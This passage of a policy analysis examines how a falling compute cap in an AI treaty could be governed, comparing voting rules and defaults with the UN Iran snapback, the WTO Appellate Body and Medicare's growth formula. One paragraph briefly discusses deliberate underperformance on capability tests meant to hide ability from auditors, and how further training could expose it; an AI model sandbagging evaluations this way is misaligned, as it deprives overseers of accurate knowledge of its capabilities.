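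MIRI's rule makes the cap very hard to raise, because a Chinese or American delegate can block an increase alone. Under the combined rule, that delegate would need five allies on a council of fifteen. But MIRI's rule also lets the same delegate block a cut, and since a fixed cap loosens in practice, a stalemate favours whichever government wants the looser limit.

An emergency cut may not even last the thirty days. The agreement gives each council member a general veto over decisions of the technical body, which the Director-General heads. It doesn't make clear whether the veto applies during those thirty days. If it does, the cut lasts only until the United States or China vetoes it.

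MIRI expects that other powerful states may join the council. Each would add another veto unless the members changed the voting rule at the same time. MIRI acknowledges that the agreement is most flexible when few parties have to approve a change. A council of fifteen that decided by consensus could raise the cap only if all fifteen agreed, which might please supporters of a strict limit, but any one member could also block a cut.

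MIRI relies on its ban on efficiency research to deal with algorithmic progress. If the ban worked perfectly, g would be 1, and a fixed cap would be as effective as a falling one. MIRI thinks the ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research, and governments could interview them.

Without this research ban, the fixed cap would not stay effective for long. MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run at the cap would match that model after one year. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, it would take less than six months. Lowering the cap on a schedule would be compatible with the ban and would help if some research continued despite it.

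MIRI's proposed agreement blocks training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP by default. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be at the data centre and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The earlier If Anyone Builds It draft lets a developer go ahead if the agency hasn't replied within thirty days, although the agency can extend its deadline as often as it likes. A backlog or a dispute between governments would therefore stop a run under the agreement but could let it start under the earlier draft.

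MIRI has already accepted that, for individual runs, a failure to decide should mean no training. The combined rule applies a similar principle to the cap. In practice, though, a developer whose run is waiting for approval has a strong reason to press the inspectors for a decision, while if the cap becomes too generous, nobody in particular loses money and the developers who benefit have no reason to complain.

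MIRI suggests ending the restrictions when certain conditions are met, instead of on a set date. The conditions might include several years in which researchers repeatedly solve AI safety problems, agreement among experts that the methods will work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. The details are open, but the two governments would presumably have to agree that the conditions had been met. A supermajority of experts, as in the combined rule, might recognise success sooner than two rival governments could. It might also declare success too early, which either government could prevent under MIRI's rule.

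### Plans that limit something other than FLOP

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes a scenario in which large-scale AI research and development first stops for about six months in 2029, according to one of its supplements, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*. The United States and China then negotiate the terms on which training can resume. They agree on which algorithms to allow and on a "capabilities schedule" that sets out which capabilities are too dangerous and when some risk is worth taking. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the aim is to prevent a rapid burst of progress by AI systems that do AI research, so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 rather than within a few years.

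The default in AI 2040 Plan A changes halfway through. During the pause, developers can't train new models until the two governments reach a deal, so a government that wants to resume has to negotiate. Once training restarts, companies have to make nearly all their research public. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes an explanation of what happens if one government dislikes what it finds: the two will "talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". Without an agreement, whatever it objected to presumably continues, so the government that wants a restriction has to persuade the other.

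Plan A also takes nearly the opposite approach to compute and algorithms from a falling cap. It calls for most of the improvement in AI to come from larger training runs, and for governments to slow algorithmic progress, on the expectation that many new algorithms would leak to secret projects if companies discovered them. The combined rule lets researchers keep finding better methods and lowers the compute cap to compensate. If both governments could hold algorithmic progress down, Plan A would let them control the speed of AI progress by choosing how fast training runs grow. Otherwise, the larger runs would add to the gains from better methods.

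The AI Futures Project's proposals for the United States are simpler and don't require a deal with anyone. One is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Another would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

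A limit set as a percentage loosens as companies buy more chips. If a company doubles its total compute in a year while training efficiency triples, the 5% share provides six times as much effective compute as before. The government is supposed to notice this by testing the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and to raise the minimums if progress is too fast. It would start with a 5% minimum for safety research, check that the published work wasn't mainly improving capabilities, and later raise that minimum to 25%.

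Companies would have a reason to make their models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could catch this, for example by training a model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. Any review body that tightened a compute cap in response to test results would face the same problem.

Another of its options sets a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the government would require each company to keep that chance below a figure such as 1% a month. The United States could lower the ceiling if China adopted similar rules, or raise it if China sped up. That flexibility makes sense for a country acting alone, which may fall behind if its rivals don't slow down, but it would be dangerous in a treaty because each side could justify a higher limit by pointing to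 the other.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best option if the government runs it well, because it rewards companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. But the project admits that a government could use subjective risk estimates to punish a company it dislikes. A compute limit that applies equally to everyone is harder to abuse this way, which is a reason to keep a numerical compute limit in the treaty even if the reviewers who adjust it consider much more than FLOP.

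Two of the American proposals would impose waiting periods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use an AI model in their research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

Under the nine-month rule, the limit on what companies can use rises automatically as models age, like the daily increases in the Alignment Forum rules. The rule also becomes more restrictive when progress speeds up. Better methods alone put a nine-month-old model behind a new one by a factor of 2.3 in effective compute if efficiency triples every year, and by a factor of 5.6 if it grows tenfold. This adjustment happens without anyone having to estimate the growth rate g in advance or vote to correct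 a wrong estimate.

A falling compute cap has no such automatic correction, so it needs a review body. The delay restricts which models can assist researchers but doesn't limit the size of the next training run, so it can't replace the cap. A treaty could include both.

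## Who bears the cost when the reviewers cannot agree?

A review body can correct the schedule only if enough members agree on the correction. If they don't, a fallback applies, which voting theorists call the reversion point. In most treaties the fallback is last year's rule, but under the combined rule it is a lower cap.

An automatic fall mostly changes who loses from a deadlock rather than solving it. It shifts the burden of winning a vote from members who want a tighter limit, who bear it under a flat cap, to members who want a looser one.

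### Two states that want different caps

Suppose a treaty has two members, and both must consent to any change. The cap starts at 10^25 FLOP, which is the level state A wants, and state B wants 10^23. If the cap does not fall by default, A refuses every cut and the cap stays at 10^25.

If the cap now falls threefold a year in small daily steps, B refuses to hold it until it has dropped a hundredfold, which takes log 100 / log 3 = 4.2 years. Both states then want the fall to stop, so they agree to hold the cap at 10^23. It stays there because B refuses to raise it.

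The falling cap lets B win by stalling, as A could under the flat cap, but it hasn't made either state more willing to compromise. B doesn't have to argue for a lower cap, because it can ask for another study, quarrel over the agenda or send no delegate, and the cap falls in the meantime.

### Buying an earlier deal

The two states might settle sooner if one can pay the other. Suppose A wants the cap at 10^25 and would pay $3 billion a year to avoid each factor of ten below that, while B wants it at 10^23 and would pay $1 billion a year to avoid each factor of ten above that. Once the cap falls to 10^23, A loses $6 billion a year. A cap of 10^25 would cost B $2 billion a year, so A could pay B $4 billion a year to keep the cap there permanently, and both would be better off.

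Under a flat cap, the same two states would also end up at 10^25, but A would pay nothing. If B were the one that cared three times as much, both defaults would lead to 10^23, and under the flat cap B would have to pay for it. So when payments work smoothly, the default determines which state pays but has little effect on the cap.

The two states can also reach a deal if one is less patient than the other. Suppose B gives each year about 75% of the weight of the year before, while A gives it 95%. By the same measure of loss, both would then prefer an immediate, permanent cap of 3 × 10^23 to the schedule. B would get most of what it wants now instead of waiting four years, and A would end up with a cap three times higher than the one it was heading for. Any level between about 1.6 × 10^23 and 7 × 10^23 would suit them both. If they were equally patient, no such deal would be possible, because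 whatever one gained the other would lose.

Payments to compensate for losses often fail in practice. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, compared German federalism with the European Community, two systems in which governments had to agree unanimously, or nearly so, to change a common policy. He found that compensation fails when governments can't put a price on a loss, such as a loss of sovereignty, or can't predict its size or who will bear it. It also fails when everyone is losing and each government bargains only to limit its own share of the losses.

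Negotiators of a compute cap would face all of these problems. A can estimate what a delayed model costs its companies, but B can't easily put a value on a somewhat lower chance of catastrophe. Countries outside the negotiations would share the risk but have no part in the payment.

### When a harsh fallback loosens the cap

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the standard account of how a fallback affects a vote. It models an official, such as a school superintendent, who puts one budget to the voters. The official wants the largest budget that a majority will accept and knows exactly what each voter prefers. Voters vote only once, and nobody can amend the proposal. If it fails, spending is set at a level fixed by law.

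Romer and Rosenthal prove that when the fallback is below the budget the median voter wants, lowering the fallback further never shrinks the budget the official can win, and may enlarge it. Parents who think a budget is wasteful will still vote for it if the alternative is no school. If the fallback is already at or above what the median voter wants, the official can't win more than the fallback. Reformers of the time wanted spending programmes to start from zero at each review, but Romer and Rosenthal concluded that the threat of a zero budget could make agencies stronger.

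Oregon's school districts offered a test. They could spend a set amount without voter approval, and by law that amount grew 6% a year from a base tied to 1916 spending. This fallback therefore moved by formula, like the falling cap, although it stayed close to zero in districts with a tiny base. From 1987 to 1990, the state instead guaranteed districts at least their previous year's budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

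By the same logic, a steeper schedule of cuts could produce a looser cap. Suppose the cap has reached 10^23, which is what B wants, and the next January cut will take it to 3.3 × 10^22. A chair who favours looser limits, and who alone can put proposals to a vote, offers B a choice between a cap of 3 × 10^23 and the scheduled cut. B dislikes both outcomes about equally, so it would accept a cap slightly below 3 × 10^23. If the scheduled cut were tenfold instead of threefold, B would accept almost 10^24.

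The problem gets worse if a hold lasts one year and the cap must then return to its original path. The following January's fallback would be 1.1 × 10^22, and B would accept a cap of nearly 9 × 10^23 to avoid it.

Two changes would weaken the threat. The first is to let any member make a proposal, so that someone can offer B a simple hold at 10^23. The second is to have the cap fall by 0.3% a day, so that B loses very little by rejecting a bad offer and waiting for a better one. The second change works only if the cap doesn't drop sharply after a hold to make up for the reductions it missed.

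Romer and Rosenthal left repeated votes to later work, and the answer may depend heavily on them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a chair who makes a series of proposals, with whatever passed last as the new default. The chair gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default was, even though the voters see it coming. This result requires a rich set of possible policies. Packages that combine the cap with exemptions, chip quotas and inspections would give the chair many more ways to play members off against one another than the few she has in a vote on a single number, which is a reason to vote on the cap separately.

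### Fifteen members, two deciding votes

A larger body of fifteen members might require eight votes to tighten the cap, as in the model clause, but twelve instead of ten to hold or loosen it. If the members are ranked from strictest to loosest, an early cut passes when the eighth-strictest member wants it, because the seven stricter members will vote for it too. A hold passes when the fourth-strictest member wants it, because the eleven looser members already do. Voting theorists call these two members pivotal.

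Suppose the members' preferred caps are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with the fourth-strictest member wanting 10^23 and the eighth wanting 10^24. If the cap starts at 10^25 and the members don't pass an early cut, the number of votes needed to hold the cap determines where it stops falling.

| Votes needed to hold | Who decides when the fall stops | Members who can block a hold | Where the fall stops | Years to get there |
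|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Eighth-strictest | 8 | 10^24 | 2.1 |
| 10 | Sixth-strictest | 6 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.1 |
| 12 | Fourth-strictest | 4 | 10^23 | 4.2 |
| 15 | The strictest | 1 | 1.8 × 10^22 | 5.8 |

When it takes twelve votes to stop the cap from falling, a majority wants a hold after 2.1 years but has to wait another 2.1 years for it. By the end of that wait, eleven members favour a hold and four can still block it. The four can do this by voting no or staying away, even if they disagree about what the cap should be.

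If a hold needs only eight votes, the eighth-strictest member decides both when to speed up the fall and when to stop it. One side always has a majority when everyone votes, so the body can't deadlock. The scheduled fall would then take effect against the majority's wishes only when members abstain or fail to meet. The default would still protect against missed meetings and lazy governments, but it would give a minority that wants a stricter cap no power over a majority that wants to hold. Most of the shift in bargaining power therefore comes from requiring a supermajority to hold the cap. A default fall that a simple majority could speed up or stop would be a much milder reform.

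### Why members might reject a cut they want

The eighth-strictest member wants a cap of 10^24 but may have reason not to join the seven stricter members in cutting it from 10^25 to 10^24 on the first day. If the early cut shifts the whole later path down, the member can't stop the fall at 10^24, and the cap reaches 10^23 after 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

Over those 4.2 years, the cap would average 0.75 orders of magnitude from the member's preferred level with the early cut, and 0.5 without it. So the member will vote against a cut it thinks is right today, unless it cares far less about later years.

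If the early cut only brings later falls forward, the cap drops to 10^24 at once and stays there for 2.1 years, until the original schedule catches up. The average distance shrinks to 0.25, so the member votes yes. The fourth-strictest member is also better off, since the cap is never higher than it would have been.

Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, prove that this kind of caution is a general problem when each decision becomes the default for the next. In their basic model, two players choose between two policies repeatedly and indefinitely, and both must agree to change the current policy. Events keep changing the players' preferences, but one player always leans further towards a particular policy than the other player does.

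Each player protects the fallback it would want in the next dispute, even when it prefers the other policy for now. This causes more disputes, and a player who expects more disputes has more reason to protect its fallback. In one worked example, the players' real preferences conflict 34% of the time, but they vote against each other 77% of the time. If their preferences are far enough apart and they are patient enough, they almost never agree. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) add that even players with very similar preferences can reach complete gridlock under certain conditions.

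In their model, the problem disappears if an outside rule sets the fallback each round, because a vote then no longer affects the next round and both players vote for what they currently want. A published schedule is such a rule, as long as holds expire and early cuts don't lower the later path. This gives automatic cuts a theoretical advantage over a cap that stays wherever the last vote left it.

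Dziuda and Loeper also examine a rule with unequal voting thresholds, and their result should worry anyone who wants one-way review without a falling cap. Three members choose between two policies. Adopting the favoured policy takes two votes, but leaving it takes all three. If two votes were needed in either direction, the favoured policy would be in force 31% of the time. The unequal rule would raise this to 45% if members voted for what they wanted at the moment. But members who look ahead know they could get stuck with the policy, so they almost never adopt it, and it is in force only 0.04% of the time.

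If the favoured policy is a tight cap, making it easier to tighten than to loosen could mean that members hardly ever tighten. The numbers come from one example with two options and are not a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible. The treaty's default decline partly offsets it. In the example, the loose policy stays in place if members refuse to act. Under the combined rule, the cap falls even if they refuse an early cut.

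### When a binding decision helps

Members sometimes want a decision to bind their successors. *Mandatory Versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2012) models two parties that divide a fixed budget every year between a public good and payments to themselves. Each year a randomly chosen party proposes a division, which takes effect only if the other party accepts it. The paper compares a rule that cuts spending on the public good to zero after a refusal with one that keeps it at last year's level.

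Suppose one party on its own would spend 22% of the budget on the public good and the other 20%. The efficient share, which counts the benefits to both, is 42%. If spending falls to zero when the parties disagree, each party gets its own preferred figure whenever it proposes. If last year's spending continues instead, the paper's formulas imply that the first party raises the share to 40% as soon as it can. This assumes that power is equally likely to change hands or stay put, and that the parties give each year 90% of the weight of the one before. The first party spends more than its preferred 22% because it may be out of power next year, and its rival couldn't then cut the programme without its consent.

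In the model, both parties can gain from this protection if they are patient, power changes hands often and their preferences are similar. A majority that favours strict caps but expects to lose its seats next year might vote for a lasting cut for the same reason. Fear of losing power can therefore make members more willing to make binding decisions, while fear of getting stuck with those decisions makes them less willing.

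In that model, the parties' preferences never change, whereas estimates of algorithmic progress keep moving. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) lets the value of the public good change over time. Using last year's spending as the fallback then generally leads to waste, because spending either gets stuck at an outdated level or depends on which party makes the proposal. The paper shows that temporary changes to a lasting programme can fix this when there are two periods, and that expiry dates can do so over longer horizons.

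Their most flexible remedy is a rule written in advance for every circumstance. The United States extends unemployment benefits when unemployment rises, and ancient Egypt tied its tax rate to the flooding of the Nile. A treaty could set the yearly cut equal to the measured growth in training efficiency. But that growth is harder to observe than the height of the Nile, so members would argue about the measurement instead of the cap. Temporary holds and cuts that are only brought forward from later years look more practical, although a large catch-up at the end of a hold would bring back the threat that a chair who favors a looser cap could exploit.

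### No default is neutral

Someone who favours a looser cap can fairly object that these rules are biased, because the strict side wins when the reviewers disagree. A flat cap seems more even-handed, since it changes only when both sides consent.

But a flat cap loosens in practice as training becomes more efficient, so deadlock can move the effective limit under either default. If efficiency grows threefold a year, then after the 4.2 years of the two-state example, the cap allows what 10^27 FLOP would have allowed at the start. B, which started a factor of 100 from the limit it wanted, is now a factor of 10,000 away.

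Scharpf described this problem in policies that governments make together. When governments first negotiate a common policy, they can walk away if they dislike the terms, so the original bargain is likely to suit everyone. Later, failure to agree keeps the old policy in place, even as it fits changing circumstances less and less well. The European Community's farm subsidies generated huge surpluses that it had to buy, store and dispose of, but a single government that still preferred the subsidies could block reform. Scharpf assumes that leaving is impossible or very damaging, which may not hold for an AI treaty.

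The reply is strong but incomplete. If A also cares about capability, it will not want a limit equivalent to 10^27 FLOP either. It should agree to cut a flat cap often enough to keep the equivalent at 10^25, and B would accept because it prefers even that to drift. Deadlock under a flat cap would then be much less damaging than it looks. But A will offset only the progress it admits is happening. If A insists on the lowest estimate, 1.6 times a year, when the true figure is 3, the effective compute allowed under the cap still almost doubles every year.

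The schedule isn't neutral either, and whether it favours the strict side depends on how fast efficiency actually grows. The next table shows how much starting-year compute would match a run at the cap after three years without agreement.

| True yearly growth in efficiency | Flat cap of 10^25 FLOP | Cap that falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 1.6-fold | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
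| Threefold | 2.7 × 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Tenfold | 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^26 |

In the threefold row, the cap falls at the rate of progress, so the schedule preserves the original limit exactly. If B cares about capability rather than the legal number, it would never reach its goal by waiting, instead of reaching it in 4.2 years. At 1.6-fold growth, B would reach its goal in 7.3 years. At tenfold growth, even the falling cap loosens in practice, and B needs eight votes on a fifteen-member body to change that. Only a default that fell at exactly the rate of progress, which nobody knows in advance, would favour neither side.

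Drafters therefore must choose which side has to gather the votes. Any argument for placing that burden on the side that wants a looser cap has to rest on evidence about g and on the harm a mistake in either direction would do, not on an appeal to neutrality.

The schedule can also become the outdated policy that Scharpf warned about. If algorithmic progress stopped in year three and holding the cap needed twelve of fifteen votes, four members could keep it falling towards its floor even if the other eleven voted for a hold.

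## Have automatic defaults held in other institutions?

On paper, six members of a fifteen-member body could keep a compute cap falling even if the other nine voted to stop it. Governments might not tolerate that for long. No compute treaty exists to test this, but three institutions have used automatic defaults: the UN Security Council for sanctions on Iran, the World Trade Organization (WTO) for settling disputes, and the United States for doctors' fees under Medicare, its public health insurance for older people.

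At the Security Council and the WTO, the automatic outcome took effect despite strong objections, but the objectors then blocked the appointment of the people meant to administer it. Congress postponed Medicare's automatic cuts for twelve years and then abolished them.

### Turning the veto around

A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. This was an obstacle to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Iran would accept limits on its nuclear programme if the Council lifted its sanctions, but if Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could veto new sanctions.

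Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, avoided this problem by having the Council vote on whether to keep sanctions lifted instead of whether to restore them. UN Press' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces the text. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then had thirty days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, and if no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. If the resolution failed, the provisions of six earlier sanctions resolutions came back into force.

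A veto would now restore the sanctions instead of preventing them, a procedure that became known as the snapback. A single government could start the snapback, and a permanent member could then make sure it went through. This is far more one-sided than the combined rule for a compute cap, under which no single government can speed up the cap's fall.

The United States was the first to try to use the procedure, in August 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Most of the Council, including Britain and France, replied that it no longer had the right to do so because it had left the deal two years earlier. The Council held no vote. The United States declared that the sanctions were back, but the UN did not restore them.

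France, Germany and Britain, which were still in the deal, sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. They offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran cooperated with nuclear inspectors again, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the inspectors' agency on 9 September, but the three governments thought it was not enough.

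On 19 September, the resolution to keep sanctions on Iran lifted received four votes in favour (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions, according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. It needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the existing arrangement by six months, and that failed by the same margin. The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025).

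So a default can take effect on time even when two great powers oppose it. But the threat of the default did not produce a compromise, despite thirty days of intense diplomacy and a specific offer.

The rule had the same wording both times, but it failed in 2020, when most governments denied that anyone had validly triggered it. A compute cap that falls every 1 January needs no trigger, and a treaty could list each year's figure so that nobody had to calculate it. Governments could still argue about whether a hold had expired or whether a vote to loosen the cap had been valid.

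### Sanctions without monitors

Iran, Russia and China never accepted the result. Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to UN Press' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia and China argue that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was originally due to expire. The UN Secretariat, however, considers the sanctions to have been back in force since 27 September 2025 and has restored the sanctions list and the sanctions committee's website, according to UN Press' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

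The snapback also revived that committee, known as the 1737 Committee, and a panel of experts to report on violations. The Council has to appoint the panel's members by consensus. In April 2026, Russia and China apparently rejected the Secretariat's candidates, according to the *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. They also opposed an American request to update the sanctions list.

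The 1737 Committee also needed a chair. The Council settles the chairs of all its committees and working groups as a package, and Russia and China refused to accept any package that included this committee. As of July 2026, none of these bodies had a chair. It was the longest such gap since the Council began recording these appointments in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The dispute over Iran had held up work on unrelated subjects, such as children in armed conflict.

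Russia and China tried to keep meetings about the committee off the Council's agenda in March and again in June. They lost eleven to two both times, because the Council decides procedural questions by an ordinary vote, with no veto. They could block an appointment, however, because it needed their consent.

The panel's mandate was also set to expire, on 26 September 2026. On 17 September, eleven of the fifteen Council members voted for a one-year extension proposed by the United States, but Russia and China vetoed it. The Council had by then gone a year without a working panel (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The sanctions remained in effect, according to the Associated Press (2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). By 1 October, the United States was pressing for a new multilateral monitoring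 body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

The sanctions remain in force until a vote ends them, but the monitoring needed a vote to continue and lapsed without one. A compute treaty could easily repeat this mistake. If the cap fell automatically but the inspectors' mandate came up for renewal every year, a government that couldn't stop the fall could refuse to renew the mandate. The legal limit would keep falling, but nobody would know which developers were obeying it. The treaty should therefore make the inspectors' mandate and budget continue by default.

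### Trade rulings that only unanimity could stop

The WTO has used a reversed default for much longer. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel of experts could find that a country had broken the trade rules, but the finding became binding only if every member agreed to adopt it, so the losing country could block it.

Under the World Trade Organization's Dispute Settlement Understanding, in force since January 1995, members must adopt a panel's report within sixty days unless one side appeals or all members agree to reject it. They must adopt appeal rulings within thirty days unless they all agree to reject them. Rejection therefore requires the agreement of the country that won the case, and members have never rejected a ruling this way.

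Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which is supposed to have seven judges, three of whom hear each case. Each judge can serve up to two four-year terms. The WTO's members appoint judges by ordinary consensus, so one government can block an appointment.

The United States had complained for years that the WTO's appeals judges overstepped their mandate, treated their past rulings as precedent and missed their deadlines. It blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016 and all appointments from 2017. Only one judge was left after 10 December 2019, and that judge's term ended in November 2020. By early 2025, 130 of the 166 members had backed a proposal to start filling the seats, and the United States had blocked it more than eighty times.

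The empty seats blocked rulings because the original agreement bars members from adopting a panel's report until any appeal is over, and no appeal can finish while the body has no judges. On 18 December 2019, the United States became the first country to appeal a ruling to the disabled body, in a dispute with India over steel duties. Indonesia did the same in 2022 over its restrictions on nickel ore exports, and India in 2023 over tariffs on technology goods. Losing countries have in effect regained the veto they gave up in 1995, even though the rule that removed it is still in force.

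The European Union, China and several other members set up a substitute in 2020, in which arbitrators hear the appeals. It binds only the countries that choose to join, and the United States did not join.

The same agreement protects the lower panels much better. If the two sides can't agree on a panel's members within twenty days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General, who then has ten days to choose them. Panels therefore continued to hear cases after appeals stopped. The WTO's members had foreseen that a government might obstruct appointments for a single case, but they didn't include a similar safeguard for the permanent court.

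### What if nobody appoints the reviewers?

Governments would also have to agree on the members of a review body for a compute cap. Suppose appointments need consensus and one government rejects every nominee until all fifteen seats are empty. At the WTO, this would suspend the rulings, but a cap that falls by default would keep falling. A government that wanted a looser cap would only hurt itself by emptying the body, since a hold needs the votes of ten members.

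A government that wanted a stricter cap would have more to gain from blocking appointments. An earlier section recommended counting votes against all fifteen seats, so that members can't loosen the cap when few colleagues turn up. Under that rule, if the government blocked six appointments and let the others through, the nine members couldn't stop the cap from falling even if they all agreed, but eight of them could still tighten it further. Counting only filled seats would be worse, because six of the nine could then loosen the cap for everyone, so it is safer to keep the seats filled.

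If training efficiency grew faster than the cap fell, a government that wanted a looser cap would be happy to leave the expert body's seats empty, because nobody could then vote for extra cuts. So a default decline makes blocking appointments less attractive only when the schedule is about right or too strict.

Existing rules suggest several ways to fill the seats without consensus. A treaty could copy the WTO's rule for panels and have an official appoint someone after a deadline. The official would also need protection, perhaps a roster of candidates agreed in advance. Security Council Report discusses choosing committee chairs by alphabetical order, regional rotation or lot, but cautions that some countries might get jobs that don't suit them. A lottery would work quite well for a technical body if the pool were qualified.

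Under UN Security Council Resolution 2231, a joint commission reviewed proposals for nuclear trade with Iran, and its recommendations counted as approved unless the Council rejected them within five working days. A compute treaty could also approve nominees by default, so that a government would need allies to reject one.

Sitting members could stay on until their successors take office. This would avoid vacancies, but it would give any government that likes the current members a reason to block new ones.

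Temporary arrangements may be weaker than they look. While the Security Council's committees have no chairs, the Council's president, who changes every month, carries out their urgent duties. The presidents have done the bare minimum, partly because the work is heavy and partly because some members think there would be less pressure to agree on chairs if the committees worked normally. China, which held the presidency in May 2026, chose not to circulate the 1737 Committee's report, and Colombia had to do so in June.

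The tribunal that decides whether a vote counts as loosening also needs protection. If a legal challenge suspended a scheduled cut until the tribunal ruled, a government could freeze the cap indefinitely by blocking appointments to the tribunal and then filing a challenge, much as countries now appeal WTO rulings to a court with no judges. Each cut should therefore take effect while any challenge to it is pending, but a vote to loosen the cap should not take effect until the tribunal rules.

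### Medicare's cuts that kept growing

Medicare's formula is closer to a falling cap in that it scheduled new cuts year after year. Congress created the "sustainable growth rate" in the Balanced Budget Act of 1997 to control spending on doctors. Each year, Medicare set a target for the growth of total spending by multiplying four factors: changes in the price of doctors' services, in the number of patients, in national income per head, and in spending because of new laws. If prices rose by 2%, patient numbers by 1% and income per head by 2%, with no new laws, the target grew by about 5%. When cumulative spending exceeded the cumulative target, the formula lowered the following year's fees without anyone having to vote for the cut.

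A cut of about 5% took effect in 2002, and doctors protested. Congress stopped the next cut soon after it began and did not let any later cut stand.

| Date | Scheduled cut in fees | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2002 | About 5% | It took effect |
| 2003 | 4.4% | Congress replaced it with a small rise |
| July 2008 | 10.6% | Congress cancelled it over the president's veto |
| 2010 | About 21% | Congress postponed it several times, for weeks or months |
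| January 2012 | 27.4% | Congress postponed it twice to cover the year |
| April 2015 | About 21% | Congress repealed the formula |

The cuts grew because postponing them left the gap between spending and the target in place. From late 2006, the laws that postponed a cut also required Medicare to calculate later fees as if the postponement had never happened, so each new cut included the postponed ones. A compute cap that had to catch up after a hold would work the same way, and three years of holds would lead to an 81-fold drop in one January. Medicare's experience is a warning against this design, because Congress had accepted a 5% cut, but by the time the scheduled cut passed 20%, almost nobody in Washington thought it should happen.

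Congress could loosen the formula by passing an ordinary law, which takes a majority in each house and the president's signature. In practice, the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate. A formal supermajority rule probably would not have saved the formula, because the House passed the repeal by 392 votes to 37 and the Senate by 92 to 8. A similar majority on a fifteen-member review body would be about fourteen votes, and loosening the cap takes only ten.

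Congress had already once won the two thirds of those voting in each house needed to override a veto. After President George W. Bush vetoed the bill cancelling the 10.6% cut in July 2008, the House voted to override by 383 to 41 and the Senate by 70 to 26.

The Senate's 60-vote requirement made it harder to loosen the formula permanently. In October 2009, a bill to scrap the accumulated cuts without paying for the change won only 47 votes. Congress kept passing short postponements instead, seventeen by 2015, and usually covered their cost with savings elsewhere, largely in other health programmes. The formula therefore constrained Congress even when its cuts never took effect, because loosening it usually meant finding the money first.

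A compute treaty would have no equivalent of the budget rule unless its drafters wrote one. They could require that any vote to keep the cap from falling also offer something in return, such as more inspections or a lower limit on unmonitored chips.

The formula also had a flaw that a compute cap would not share. It set a single spending target for all doctors and cut everyone's fees when they exceeded it, so a doctor who ordered fewer tests gained nothing unless hundreds of thousands of colleagues did the same. Under a cap on each training run, every developer would know exactly what it must do to comply. Part of Medicare's failure therefore came from this particular formula and is weaker evidence against scheduled cuts in general.

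### Which defaults took effect?

Whether a default held depended less on the number of votes needed to undo it than on whether enough people wanted to keep it. At the WTO, every ruling has a winner, who alone can prevent its rejection. At the Security Council, nine governments wanted the sanctions back or at least refused to keep them lifted. In Congress, lower fees for doctors benefited taxpayers and patients, who hardly noticed, while the doctors who stood to lose were well organised and had supporters in both parties.

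Under the combined rule, six of the fifteen members can block a hold, but they have to be willing to do it every year. Developers and their governments will know exactly what they would lose from a cut, while the benefit, a somewhat lower risk of catastrophe, will be spread across the world. This situation looks more like Medicare than the WTO. Members might support the schedule in principle and still find a reason to delay the next cut, as Congress did. Choosing some members from countries without large AI developers would help, since those countries would have less to lose from a strict cap.

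Medicare's history also suggests that small cuts are easier to defend than large ones, although the politics of doctors' fees changed in other ways over those years. A cap that falls a little every day gives its opponents no large cut to rally against, as long as holds aren't followed by a large catch-up cut.

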